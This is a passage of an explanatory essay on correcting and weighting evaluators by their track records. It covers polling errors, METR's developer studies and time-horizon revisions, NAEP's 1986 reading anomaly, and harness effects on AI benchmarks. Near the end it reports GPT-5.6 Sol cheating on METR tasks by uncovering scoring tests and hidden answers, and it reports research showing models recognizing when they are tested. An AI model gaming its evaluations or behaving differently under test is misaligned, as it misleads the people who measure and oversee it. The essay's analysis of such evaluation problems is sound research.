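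Longer records reduce this problem but don't remove it. If each of the 32 firms has a true average miss of 2.4 points, the firm with the best record after ten independent cases will have an average miss of about 1.3. Over the next ten cases, its average will regress to about 2.4. An assessor who picks the best past performer should therefore judge that firm mainly on results that came after the choice.

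### Different questions

A good record on one kind of question may not apply to another. Using the same method in the same week, AtlasIntel missed the national House vote by 0.3 points and the Texas Senate race by 6.2. Its success in a presidential election also didn't carry over to New Jersey, where a different set of people voted in an odd-year race for governor. FiftyPlusOne found that special elections, held to fill vacant seats, helped predict the national result until 2018 but not afterward. It suspects that special-election voters now differ systematically from November voters.

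Cooke's method has the same weakness. Organizations convene expert panels because nobody knows the answers they need, so researchers can rarely check whether weighting experts by their performance on the calibration questions improves the panel's answers to the real ones.

### When should a record change the weight?

Equal weights are a sensible starting point, after correcting for known biases. An assessor has good reason to move away from them when:

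- the record covers many separate occasions (AtlasIntel's ten polls from 2024 all come from one election);
- the evaluators differ greatly in the unpredictable part of their errors;
- the evaluator has been right when it disagreed with the others;
- its good results continued after the assessor singled it out;
- the new question resembles the earlier ones, and the evaluator still uses the same methods.

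If only some of these conditions hold, the weights should move only partway. AtlasIntel met the third condition in 2026, but its record covered few elections, so its next poll might have deserved a little extra weight.

How much weight to give one pollster often matters less than it seems. The seven late Texas Senate polls that Gibbs lists gave Talarico an average lead of 3.4 points. Leaving out AtlasIntel reduces that to 3.0, and doubling its weight raises it to 3.7. Talarico won by 12 points, so all three averages were too low by more than 8.

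## When can results from different periods be compared?

Anyone who corrects or weights an evaluator by its track record assumes that its errors still follow the same pattern. People make a similar assumption whenever they say that a pass rate or a polling lead has gone up since the last test. Subtracting the error equation for the earlier date from the one for the later date gives

**change in result = change in truth + drift + change in shared error + difference between the sampling errors**

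*Drift* is a change in the evaluator's bias or in what its test measures. If the bias is the same on both dates, it cancels, however large it is. An institute that always marks 4 points too generously reports every pass rate 4 points too high but every change correctly. The sampling errors don't cancel, because each test has its own. The variance of the change is

***s*₁²/*n*₁ + *s*₂²/*n*₂ + *d*²**

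where *s*² is the variance of one observation on each date, *n* is the number of observations, and *d* is the standard deviation of the drift and the change in shared error together.

A change between two small samples is therefore less certain than either result. Suppose the invented institute recorded 5 passes in 10 for last year's version of a model and 7 in 10 for this year's. The standard errors are 15.8 and 14.5 points, and the 20-point rise has a standard error of 21.4 points. With 1,000 trials of each version, the standard error of the rise would fall to 2.1 points, but if the institute's marking typically drifts by 3 points a year, including that drift raises it to 3.7. Even without drift, the institute needs twice as many trials on each date to measure a change as precisely as a single pass rate. The change between the UK institute's two cyber results, 3 of 10 and 6 of 10, is similarly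 uncertain even before allowing for drift.

Comparing an evaluator's results from two dates reduces bias only if the bias is stable enough. Suppose the bias has a standard deviation of *b* on every date and a correlation of *r* between dates. The change in bias between dates has a variance of 2*b*²(1 − *r*), compared with *b*² for the bias in a single result, so bias affects the comparison less than it affects a single result only if *r* is above one half. If *b* is 4 points, the change in bias has a standard deviation of 1.8 points when *r* is 0.9 and 5.7 points when *r* is zero. The same rule applies when an assessor subtracts an evaluator's last error from its new result, because the remaining error is also the difference between two errors.

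### The polls of November 2026

Polls in the 2026 midterms erred in the opposite direction from polls in recent presidential elections. Pew Research Center examined 27 races for governor and senator and found that polls understated the Democratic margin by about 4 points on average, and by at least 2 points in 21 of the races. In 2020, state-level presidential polls had overstated Joe Biden's margin by about 4 points.

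When polling error changes direction between two years, the measured change is off by more than either poll. In a hypothetical state, polls show Democrats 5 points ahead in both 2020 and 2026. If the polls were 4 points too favorable to Democrats in 2020 and 4 points too unfavorable in 2026, the true lead rose from 1 point to 9, even though the polls showed no change.

Correcting for the old bias would also have increased the error. Suppose an assessor had concluded from earlier elections that polls lean 3 points toward the Democrats. Subtracting 3 from the 9-point Democratic lead in the final House polls gives 6, which raises the error from about 5 points to 8. Halving the correction would have given an error of about 6.5 points.

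G. Elliott Morris of Strength In Numbers thinks likely-voter models caused most of the error, and he supports this by comparing pollsters' figures for registered voters and likely voters. In the last three weeks of the campaign, pollsters published both figures for a race 32 times, and the likely-voter figure was more Republican in 25 of those pairs. In those 25, the likely-voter figures missed by an average of 4.4 points and the registered-voter figures by 2.6.

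This comparison is weaker than it looks. Morris selected the pairs in which the likely-voter figure was more Republican, and in a year when polls understated Democrats, that figure will usually be further from the result. Including the other seven pairs would probably narrow the gap. Even in the selected pairs, the voter models account for only about 1.8 of the 4.4 points. Morris thinks the worst models were those that relied heavily on past voting, but he has a stake in the argument because he runs a poll that relies on people's own statements about whether they will vote.

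His explanation is still plausible, because a voter model can become biased without anyone changing it. In his polls, people who had skipped the 2024 election but said they would definitely vote in 2026 favored Democrats by about 50 points. Suppose such people cast 8% of the votes and everyone else favors Democrats by 11 points. The true lead is then 14 points, but a model that drops everyone without a recent voting record shows a lead of 11. If the same 8% had favored Republicans by 8 points, the true lead would have been 9.5, and the same model would have overstated the lead. Joy Wilke of the Democratic polling firm BlueLabs estimated that infrequent voters, a separate group, moved from favoring Donald Trump by 7 or 8 points in 2024 to favoring Democrats by 16.

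For his own poll, Morris also expected too few Democratic voters. He weighted the sample to match the 2024 result, in which Trump won by 1.5 points. Differences in turnout should then have moved the sample about 6.5 points toward the Democrats, but his model moved it only 3. His final poll missed the House margin by only 2 points, less than this shortfall of about 3.5, so some other error must have partly offset it.

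Pew Research Center considers it too early to identify the causes of the polling error, since data on who voted take time to compile. It also notes that pollsters have worked hard over several elections to represent Republicans adequately. If those adjustments contributed to the error, the pollsters had already corrected for their past bias, and an assessor who subtracted that bias corrected for it a second time.

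### Two experiments with software developers

A change in who takes part in a study can cause drift even if the design stays the same. METR (2026), a research organization that measures what AI systems can do, ran two experiments on whether AI tools help experienced open-source developers work faster. Developers listed tasks they planned to do on their own projects, METR randomly allowed or disallowed AI for each task, and the developers recorded how long each one took. The first experiment used data from February to June 2025, and the second began that August.

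| Experiment | Change in task time when AI was allowed | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025, original developers | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Late 2025, 10 returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Late 2025, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

In the first row, developers took longer with AI. For the returning developers, the ratio of task time with AI to task time without it fell from 1.19 to 0.82, or by 31%. If METR's intervals are 95% intervals and the results are independent, the interval for this change runs from 5% to 50%. It excludes zero, so sampling error alone probably doesn't explain the change. On a logarithmic scale, the interval is about twice as wide as the one for the first result and 14% wider than the one for the second.

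But the two results don't cover the same developers or the same kinds of tasks. The +19% covers all the original developers, while the −18% covers only the ten who came back. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. By then, more developers were unwilling to do half their work without AI, so the experiment probably lost people who expected the most from AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One said they avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without.

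Randomization can't correct for developers holding back tasks, because it happens after they have chosen which tasks to submit. Suppose AI saves 10% of the time on half of all tasks and 50% on the other half, an average of 30%. If developers hold back half of the tasks with the larger saving, the average among those they submit falls to 23%, however many they submit.

METR concludes that the second experiment probably understates the benefit of AI and that developers were likely faster with AI in early 2026 than a year earlier. It calls its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the increase. Even the direction of the bias is less certain because developers who ran several AI agents at once found it hard to record the time for a single task, and some said the quality of their work differed when they used AI.

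In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, the blogger TFD (2026) looked for signs of selection in METR's published data. TFD estimated that AI saved 6% of developers' time overall, with a saving of 12% on tasks where they had expected it to save at least an hour and 5% on the rest. This fits METR's explanation, although TFD chose the one-hour cutoff partly because it produced a large difference. TFD also estimated that the saving would be about 20% if half the tasks and developers were missing and AI would have helped them unusually much. TFD offers this figure only as a rough indication because nobody has data on the missing tasks.

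### Changing the test

METR also publishes a measure called the *time horizon*, which people often use to follow AI progress over several years. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task that it should complete half the time. Length is measured by how long the task takes a human expert. METR runs each model on a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and fits a curve relating success to task length.

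In January 2026, METR expanded its task set from 170 tasks to 228. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that 73 tasks were added, 15 removed and 53 revised, often because the instructions were confusing, the scoring had errors, or models could easily cheat. METR also switched to different software for running the tests. It re-estimated the time horizons of 14 of the 33 models it had measured before, including these seven.

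| 50% time horizon, in minutes | Old tasks | New tasks | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 version | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4, November 2023 version | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 | 101 | +18% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

All but one of the new estimates lie inside the old confidence intervals, so the revisions look small relative to the uncertainty. They have a larger effect on comparisons between models because the estimates for older models fell while those for newer ones rose. The time horizon grew 16-fold from the later GPT-4 to GPT-5 on the old tasks and 59-fold on the new ones. Comparing the GPT-4 figure from the old tasks with the GPT-5 figure from the new ones would give a 25-fold increase.

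The seven changes average close to zero (−4% on a logarithmic scale), so adjusting every old figure by that average would have removed almost none of this distortion.

For models released since 2023, the horizon's estimated doubling time fell from 165 days to 131. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, so it is measuring a slightly different trend. For the whole period since 2019, the doubling time stayed at 196 days, but METR had not rerun the models from before 2023, so the old and new calculations used the same estimates for them. The fall in the GPT-4 estimates suggests that those early estimates might also have fallen on the new tasks.

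In March 2026, METR corrected an error in its statistical program. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) explains that this reduced the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% but had less effect on earlier ones. METR's curve for the probability of success on a task of length *t* is

**probability of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)**

where *h* is the 50% time horizon and β is the steepness of the curve. The faulty program penalized large values of β, which made all the curves slightly too flat.

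A flatter curve raises a strong model's horizon and lowers a weak model's. Suppose a strong model completes 80% of one-hour tasks and a weak one completes 20%. With β at 1, their horizons are 4 hours and 15 minutes, a 16-fold difference. With β at 0.8, the strong model's curve falls to 50% at a longer task length, so its horizon rises to 5.7 hours. The weak model is already below 50% at one hour, so its horizon falls to 10.6 minutes. The difference is now 32-fold, although neither model's success rate on one-hour tasks has changed. METR's penalty was milder than in this example, but its error also exaggerated the growth between weak and strong models.

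Comparisons become less reliable as models approach the limit of what a test can measure. Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours, and no task in the set was longer than 30 hours. When METR left out the publicly available tasks, about 15% of the set, this estimate fell by 40%, while most other models' estimates changed by 5% to 10%. The drop came mainly from a handful of machine-learning research tasks on which Opus 4.6 did very well. Replacing its occasional failures on tasks under 15 minutes with successes also lowered the estimate, from 12 hours to 9, because the fitted curve could then be steeper. METR now warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

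Procedures can also change while the tasks stay the same. Anthropic publishes its models' scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software repair tasks, but has changed its testing procedure since Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It tested that model on 489 of the tasks with a planning tool. For Claude 4, it used all 500 tasks, removed the planning tool and turned off the model's reasoning mode. It seems to have kept this setup through Claude Opus 4.5, then turned reasoning on for Opus 4.6. Any rise in the score between those two models therefore mixes the effect of the new setting with any improvement in the model.

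Some changes in procedure matter less than others. Starting with its o3-mini model, OpenAI used 477 of the 500 tasks. A model that scored 60% on those 477 would score between 57% and 62% on the full set, depending on its results on the other 23. Anthropic averaged 5 runs for Opus 4.5 and 25 for Opus 4.6, and averaging more runs reduces random variation without adding bias. An assessor can't put similar limits on the effect of new tools or a reasoning mode unless somebody tests the same model with and without them.

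### The reading scores of 1986

Officials at the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), which tests samples of American students aged 9, 13 and 17, faced this problem with their 1986 reading results. Average scores had fallen sharply since 1984 at ages 9 and 17 but risen slightly at 13. *Drop in Scores On Reading Test Baffles Experts* (Rothman, 1988) reports that the officials found no similar declines in state assessments or commercial tests. They postponed their report on reading trends and examined possible causes, including the explosion of the space shuttle Challenger on one of the test days.

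Beaton, Ferris and colleagues (1988), in *The NAEP 1985-86 Reading Anomaly*, ruled out inaccuracies in sampling, scaling and quality control. They suspected changes in the assessment process but could not estimate the effect of those changes from the existing data, because both the students and the test had changed between 1984 and 1986 and nobody had tried the old and new procedures at the same time.

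A panel of 15 experts had a similar suspicion. According to *NAEP's 'Anomaly' Blamed on Changes In Test's Design* (Rothman, 1988), the panel noted that students took the 1986 test 22 days earlier than the 1984 one and answered more background questions. It thought these changes might have hurt weaker readers most. One member, Jeanne Chall of Harvard, thought the decline was real and suggested that schools' move away from phonics had harmed low-achieving nine-year-olds. The panel's chairman replied that curricula don't change that fast.

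NAEP's remedy was a *bridge study*. In 1988, it gave the 1984 and 1986 versions of the test to students in the same year. The difference between the two versions in 1988 estimates the effect of the redesign, which an analyst can then remove from the earlier comparison:

**corrected change = (new version 1986 − old version 1984) − (new version 1988 − old version 1988)**

This correction assumes the redesign had the same effect in 1986 as in 1988, and it adds two more sampling errors. If all four samples are equally large and variable, the corrected change has twice the standard error of a single result, while an uncorrected change has 1.4 times. With ten trials per sample and pass rates near 50%, the corrected change would have a standard error of about 32 percentage points.

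According to Rothman (1990), in *‘Anomaly’ in 1986 Reading Results Is Reconfirmed*, Zwick, Beaton and colleagues (1990) concluded in *The Effect of Changes in the National Assessment* that reading had declined only slightly between 1984 and 1986, at all three ages, and had recovered by 1988. The steep drops probably arose because students saw the 1984 questions in a different context in 1986. Chall was therefore partly right that the decline was real, but the quick recovery is hard to reconcile with a lasting change in how schools taught reading. The researchers admitted that they didn't fully understand the results, and advised, "When measuring change, do not change the measure."

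### Testing old models again

An evaluator that changes its test can run both an old and a new AI model on the new version, even years after the old model's release, provided its developer has kept it unchanged. This comparison contains only two sampling errors, and any bias that affects both models equally cancels. Students can't be retested this way, because those who were nine in 1984 can't take a new test as nine-year-olds.

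METR did this for its 14 models. It said it left out the other 19 mainly because some were no longer publicly available, some needed major changes to the software that connects them to their tools, and some had been too weak at release to affect the trend. An evaluator therefore has to rerun old models while it still has access to them. METR ran two on the new tasks shortly before their developer withdrew them, but only with its old software.

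METR also measured the effect of its new software by running five models on the old tasks with both versions. GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better with the old software, with time horizons of 9.2 and 94 minutes, compared with 6.0 and 78 with the new version. Claude Sonnet 4.5's estimate rose from 122 minutes with the old software to 164 with the new. Three models that METR ran on the new tasks had almost the same horizons with either version. METR concluded that the changed tasks and random variation between runs mattered more than the software. It could not have separated these causes by comparing only the published totals.

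Another option is to compare models on the tasks that both versions of a test contain. METR kept 155 of its 170 original tasks and left the definitions of 115 unchanged. Using the same tasks also improves precision, since both models benefit from the easy ones and suffer from the hard ones. Suppose each model's true success rates vary across tasks with a standard deviation of 30 points, and the two models' rates have a correlation of 0.8. With *J* tasks, the choice of tasks then adds a variance of

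**2 × 0.3² × (1 − 0.8) / *J***

to the difference between the models' average scores. Giving each model its own random tasks would add five times as much.

Tasks shared between periods become less useful with age, because newer models eventually pass nearly all of them and public tasks may end up in a model's training data. An evaluator therefore has to replace tasks occasionally, and Zwick and colleagues recommended doing so gradually. They advised NAEP to use a new question for measuring long-term trends only after it had appeared in two consecutive assessments.

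### Discounting older results

When nobody can repeat the old measurement, an assessor can still give it partial weight. Medical researchers do this when they have too few patients for a full *control group*, the patients who receive the standard treatment. They add control patients from earlier trials. In 1976, the statistician Stuart Pocock proposed six conditions for using such patients, which Hatswell, Freemantle and colleagues (2020), in *Summarising salient information on historical controls*, reproduce:

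- the earlier patients received the same precisely defined standard treatment;
- they took part in a recent study with the same rules for eligibility;
- researchers evaluated the treatment in the same way;
- important patient characteristics had a similar distribution;
- the same organization ran the study, with largely the same investigators;
- nothing else suggests that the results should differ.

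Pocock's example for the last condition was a new study that recruits patients faster than the old one, which may mean that doctors selected patients differently. METR's second experiment would also fail this condition, because recruitment became harder. METR's changed tasks would fail the third condition.

Applying a constant correction to old medical data doesn't work well either. *Comparison of anticipated and actual control group outcomes in randomised trials* examined 48 comparisons from trials of childhood cancer treatments. On average, control patients did 3.8% better than researchers had expected when planning the trials. But some control groups did over 10% better than expected and others over 10% worse, so adding 3.8% to every old figure would often have given a estimate that was far off.

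Pocock's method treats the old data as less precise by modeling the old success rate as the current rate plus an unknown bias. As *On the use of non-concurrent controls in platform trials* explains, this bias has a mean of zero and a variance that the analyst sets in advance. The old result then has a variance of *v* + *d*², where *v* is its sampling variance and *d* is the standard deviation of the bias.

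A later method, the *power prior*, multiplies the amount of old data by a weight δ between 0 and 1. For pass-or-fail results, *Power gains by using external information in clinical trials* gives the formula. If the original prior is Beta(*a*, *b*) and the old test had *r* passes in *n* trials, the prior for the new test is

**Beta(*a* + δ*r*, *b* + δ(*n* − *r*))**

With δ at 0.1, for example, 200 old trials count as 20. To choose δ, an assessor can connect the two methods. For results that follow a bell curve, *Systematically Defined Informative Priors in Bayesian Estimation* notes that a weight of δ is the same as dividing the old variance by δ. Setting *v*/δ equal to *v* + *d*² gives

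**δ = *v* / (*v* + *d*²)**

Suppose the invented institute also tested its bug-fixing model a year ago, on an earlier version of the task, and the model passed 120 of 200 trials. In the new test, the same model passed 7 of 10. The table shows how the estimate changes with the assumed drift between the two tests. All the estimates use a flat prior and, for simplicity, assume the new test is unbiased.

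| Typical drift | Weight on old data (δ) | Old trials counted | Estimate and 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 200 | 60% (54% to 67%) |
| 5 points | 0.32 | 65 | 61% (50% to 72%) |
| 10 points | 0.11 | 21 | 62% (46% to 78%) |
| Old data ignored | 0 | 0 | 67% (39% to 89%) |

Even with a typical drift of 10 points, the old data narrow the interval by about a third. More old trials would add little, because at that drift any number of them counts as at most 24 new trials.

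Many medical statisticians prefer to base the weight of old data on how well it agrees with the new data. In *test-then-pool*, for example, an analyst combines the two unless a statistical test shows that they conflict. Hatswell and colleagues describe methods that reduce the weight of the old data as the disagreement grows, but warn that none is guaranteed to keep the false positive rate at the intended 5%. *Bayesian Methods Incorporating Baseline Covariates for Borrowing Historical Control Data* adds that no method can use outside data to detect more real effects while strictly controlling false positives.

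These methods are especially risky when the new sample is small, because a small sample seldom reveals a conflict. If the model's true pass rate on the new version of the task were 30% instead of 60%, Fisher's exact test would detect the conflict between ten new trials and the 200 old ones only about 38% of the time. Otherwise, an assessor using test-then-pool would combine the data and estimate a pass rate of around 60%.

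The assumed drift therefore has to come from other evidence, such as earlier cases when someone ran the same model on both versions of a test. METR's seven pairs of time horizons typically differ by a factor of about 1.6, up or down, partly because of random variation between runs.

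## Where do these methods break down for new AI evaluations?

Elections meet most of the conditions that the correction and combination formulas depend on, but new AI evaluations often don't. As a result, the estimate can be biased, and an assessor can correct the bias only if somebody measures it. The estimate can also be less certain than it looks, and the assessor then has to widen the interval by using a larger remaining bias *t*. Or it can be undefined, because the assessor has no data for part of the formula or no single quantity to estimate.

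| Assumption behind the formulas | Usual effect when it fails |
|---|---|
| Somebody scored past results against the truth | The bias correction and *t* are undefined |
| The result measures one well-defined quantity | The estimate is undefined until the assessor chooses the test conditions |
| The new case resembles the old ones | The interval is too narrow, and far outside the old range the estimate is undefined |
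| The subject doesn't react to the test | The estimate is biased, in a direction that depends on the test |
| Evaluators err independently | All results share a bias, and the interval around their average is too narrow |

### Missing ground truth

The UK's AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos Preview took over a simulated network in 3 of 10 attempts. Companies needed to know how often the model would take over their real networks, but no official will ever publish that figure, and the evaluation itself can prevent anyone from learning it.

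If an evaluator finds that a model could help attackers, the developer may withhold the model or add safeguards. If no attacks follow, the precautions may have worked, or there may have been no danger. If the evaluator finds no danger and the developer releases the model, a later attack would expose the mistake, but a year without one is only weak evidence that the evaluator was right. Suppose an assessor thinks a model is equally likely to be dangerous or harmless, and that a dangerous one has a 10% chance of causing a noticeable attack within a year. After a year without an attack, the probability that the model is dangerous falls only from 50% to 47%.

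Any record that accumulates this way will mostly contain cases where the evaluator underestimated a risk, because attacks can reveal those errors but almost nothing can reveal an overestimate.

With no scored cases, *k* is zero, so the shrinkage factor *Z* is also zero and the bias correction disappears. The evaluator may still be biased, and the uncertainty about its bias is as large as the spread of biases among evaluators. The assessor can't estimate that spread because nobody has scored the other evaluators either. The formula still gives an answer for any value of *t*, but the assessor has to choose that value by judgment.

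METR faced this problem in a study of Anthropic published on 5 November 2026. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and that AI use accounted for roughly 80% of the acceleration. Nobody can observe how fast the company would have progressed without AI. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that progress on Anthropic's own index of test scores sped up 1.9-fold, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, but that METR thought the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3. On a logarithmic scale, METR's range is about a third wider than the statistical interval. METR had no earlier estimates of this kind to score, so the extra width is presumably a judgment.

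Outsiders can't check the calculation either. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, but the company removed the most important evidence from the published report because it might help competitors. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) points out that company policy determines how much access groups like METR get.

Such arrangements can also affect which results reach the public. When METR evaluated OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. METR (2026) states that OpenAI's review didn't change the conclusions. But if developers blocked unfavorable reports, a track record built from the published ones would be biased.

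### One test, two scores

In September 2026, OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a test of unfamiliar games without instructions. ARC Prize, the organization behind the test, had run the model with two harnesses. A *harness*, also called a scaffold, is the software, tools, prompts and limits with which an evaluator runs an AI model. The Standard harness lets a model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives scores for six levels of reasoning effort.

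| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |

An assessor can't correct for the harness by subtracting a constant, because the difference ranges from 36 to 81 points for this one model. Averaging the two best scores doesn't help, since no version of Astra solves 81% of the games in any setting that ARC Prize tested. Testing more games wouldn't solve the problem either.

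ARC Prize treats the scores as answers to different questions. The Standard harness shows how models from different developers compare under the same minimal conditions. The Provider Adapter shows how well a model does with the features its developer designed for it. The result is well defined again once an assessor chooses one of these questions. The Provider Adapter score is more relevant to a company that plans to use Astra through OpenAI's own software.

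OpenAI had objected to the official harness before Astra's release. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) described running GPT-5.6 Sol with retained reasoning and condensed conversations. The Decoder reported that Sol had scored 7.8% on the official harness, which discarded its reasoning after each action. ARC Prize replied that it had left out provider-specific settings to keep comparisons fair. Both positions are reasonable, but comparing scores from different harnesses can mislead readers. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%. That comparison gives a gap of 92 points, but the gap on the Standard harness was 55.

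Smaller harness effects are common in tests where a model uses tools. The research organization Epoch AI found that changing only the scaffold shifted scores on the software repair tasks of SWE-bench Verified by up to 11 points for GPT-5 and up to 15 points for Kimi K2 Thinking. If the assessor doesn't know which scaffold an evaluator used, the scaffold's effect adds to the remaining bias. If scaffolds typically move a score of 65% by 5 points in either direction, the test's 500 tasks provide only as much information as 77 tasks would with a known scaffold.

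If a developer tunes the scaffold to its own model, it biases the results in that model's favor. But a standard scaffold can understate what a model does in a commercial product, so Epoch AI recommends comparing models with a standard scaffold and finding the limits of their ability with leading products.

Even the company that hosts a model can affect its score. Epoch AI ran openly available models on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 multiple-choice questions, through different hosting companies. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* reports that GLM-4.6 scored around 80% through some hosts and below 40% through others. Some hosts refused requests or cut answers short, and Epoch AI counted these errors as failures in this experiment, though it normally avoids doing this in its published scores. Such errors lower scores, and they were more common with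 newer models, which evaluators are usually in a hurry to test.

A fixed harness still leaves a problem of scale. In an election, one percentage point is always the same share of the votes. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that AI ability has no such scale, so a small change in a test score can reflect a large improvement or a trivial one. An assessor can safely subtract 4 points to estimate what a model would score on the same test without the evaluator's bias, but it's much harder to know how large a difference in capability those 4 points represent.

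### A model unlike its predecessors

METR struggled to estimate GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon because the model kept cheating. In some tasks, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests that METR would use to score it. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often with Sol than with any other public model it had run with the same harness.

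| How METR scored cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (its usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Outside the reliable range |

When a model seldom cheats, all three rules give nearly the same estimate, so an assessor can ignore the choice of rule. Earlier results from such models therefore can't show how wrong the usual rule is for a model that cheats often.

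Suppose a model makes 100 attempts at 16-hour tasks. It solves 30 honestly, cheats on 30 and fails 40. The success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 43% without the cheating attempts, and 60% if cheating counts as success. Under METR's curve from the previous section, with a steepness β of 0.8, these rates imply time horizons of 5.5, 11 and 27 hours. Counting cheating as success instead of failure therefore doubles the success rate and makes the time horizon almost five times as long.

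Counting cheating as failure biases the estimate downward if the model could have solved some of those tasks honestly. A little evidence on this comes from BrowseComp, a test of finding information on the web. In a correction to its report on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic flagged 11 problems that a group of agents had solved by unintended means. When it blocked the leaked answers and reran the problems, the agents still solved 8 of them. If METR could repair its tasks and repeat Sol's attempts, it might get a more useful estimate than any of the three, although long programming tasks may turn out differently from web searches.

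Discarding the attempts also removed data from some of the most informative tasks, as Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains. METR had no data left for several long ones, and the upper end of the interval became almost 900 times the lower end. The estimate of 71 hours is also more than twice the length of any task in the set, so it depends on the assumption that the curve keeps the same shape at lengths where METR has no observations.

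METR didn't consider any of the three figures robust. It relied instead on other test scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities, and concluded that Sol was not far ahead of existing models. It had stated the assumption behind such reasoning in an earlier evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, where it argued that the model was a low-risk step from its predecessor, with "no risk-critical changes to affordances, architectures or training incentives".

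This amounts to using a strong prior. Suppose an assessor expected a horizon of about 12 hours for Sol, give or take a factor of two. If METR's intervals roughly follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the estimate of 71 hours gets a weight of only 14%, and the combined estimate is about 15 hours. With the estimate of 11.3 hours, the combined estimate is just under 12. The prior nearly eliminates the gap between the estimates from the scoring rules, but it would also have hidden much of a sudden advance if Sol had been one.

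METR updated its measure in November 2026 with tasks that it estimates would take people far longer. The post by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) is titled *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*. Longer tasks reduce the need to extrapolate, but METR also added more open-ended tasks, whose answers a computer can't simply check. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A good record on programming tasks would have been a poor guide to either result.

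Tests and real work can differ in the same way. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, also from November, estimates that in October its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. Estimated success by type of work ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing code for the systems that serve models to users. Overall, the agents' 50% time horizon on OpenAI's research was probably less than 4 hours, well below METR's lowest estimate for Sol.

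Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* concludes from such comparisons that forecasts based on test scores greatly overstate how long a task AI can handle in practice. Naam suggests that tests favor clear-cut tasks because evaluators need to score them automatically. This explanation is plausible, but the figures aren't fully comparable. METR mostly timed people doing its tasks, while OpenAI estimated both how long its tasks would take and whether the agents had succeeded. An assessor who applies METR's figures to everyday research should lower the estimate and widen the interval, but these data don't establish by how much.

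### Models that recognize a test

A model that recognizes a test may behave differently than it does in ordinary use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models could tell tests from real use. The researchers showed each model 413 transcripts of tests and 333 of real use, including conversations and programming sessions. They asked the model up to five questions about each transcript, such as whether it came from an evaluation. A transcript's score was the share of the model's answers that indicated a test.

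The researchers summarized the results with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen test gets a higher score than a randomly chosen transcript of real use, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1. The models ranged from 0.76, for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5, to 0.89, for Claude Opus 4.6. The newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than that company's older models.

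Like other test results, these figures depend on the researchers' choices. All the models tended to rate transcripts written by Claude models as more like real use. Which model wrote a transcript explained 11% of the variance in scores and could change the ranking of the models under test. Li and colleagues also asked the models directly about testing, so they regard the results as an upper limit on what models notice unprompted. That limit holds only if the models answered honestly, which the researchers couldn't check.

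Anthropic looked for unprompted recognition by examining the internal activity of Claude Mythos Preview. According to *Evaluation Awareness*, a set of notes on Anthropic's report, the company found signs in about 29% of transcripts that the model was privately considering whether it might be in a test. In a breakdown by turn, 6.5% of turns showed such signs only internally, 0.8% only in the model's words, and 0.3% in both. An evaluator who read only the model's words would have missed about six in seven of the turns where Anthropic found clear signs of recognition.

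Recognizing a test biases the result only if the model acts on that recognition, and evidence on whether models do is mixed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Knecht and colleagues, who found that mentioning being tested has little effect on reasoning models' behavior, and Nayan and colleagues, who found that recognizing a test and acting on that recognition are separate abilities. A model can therefore have a high AUROC for recognizing tests without biasing the result.

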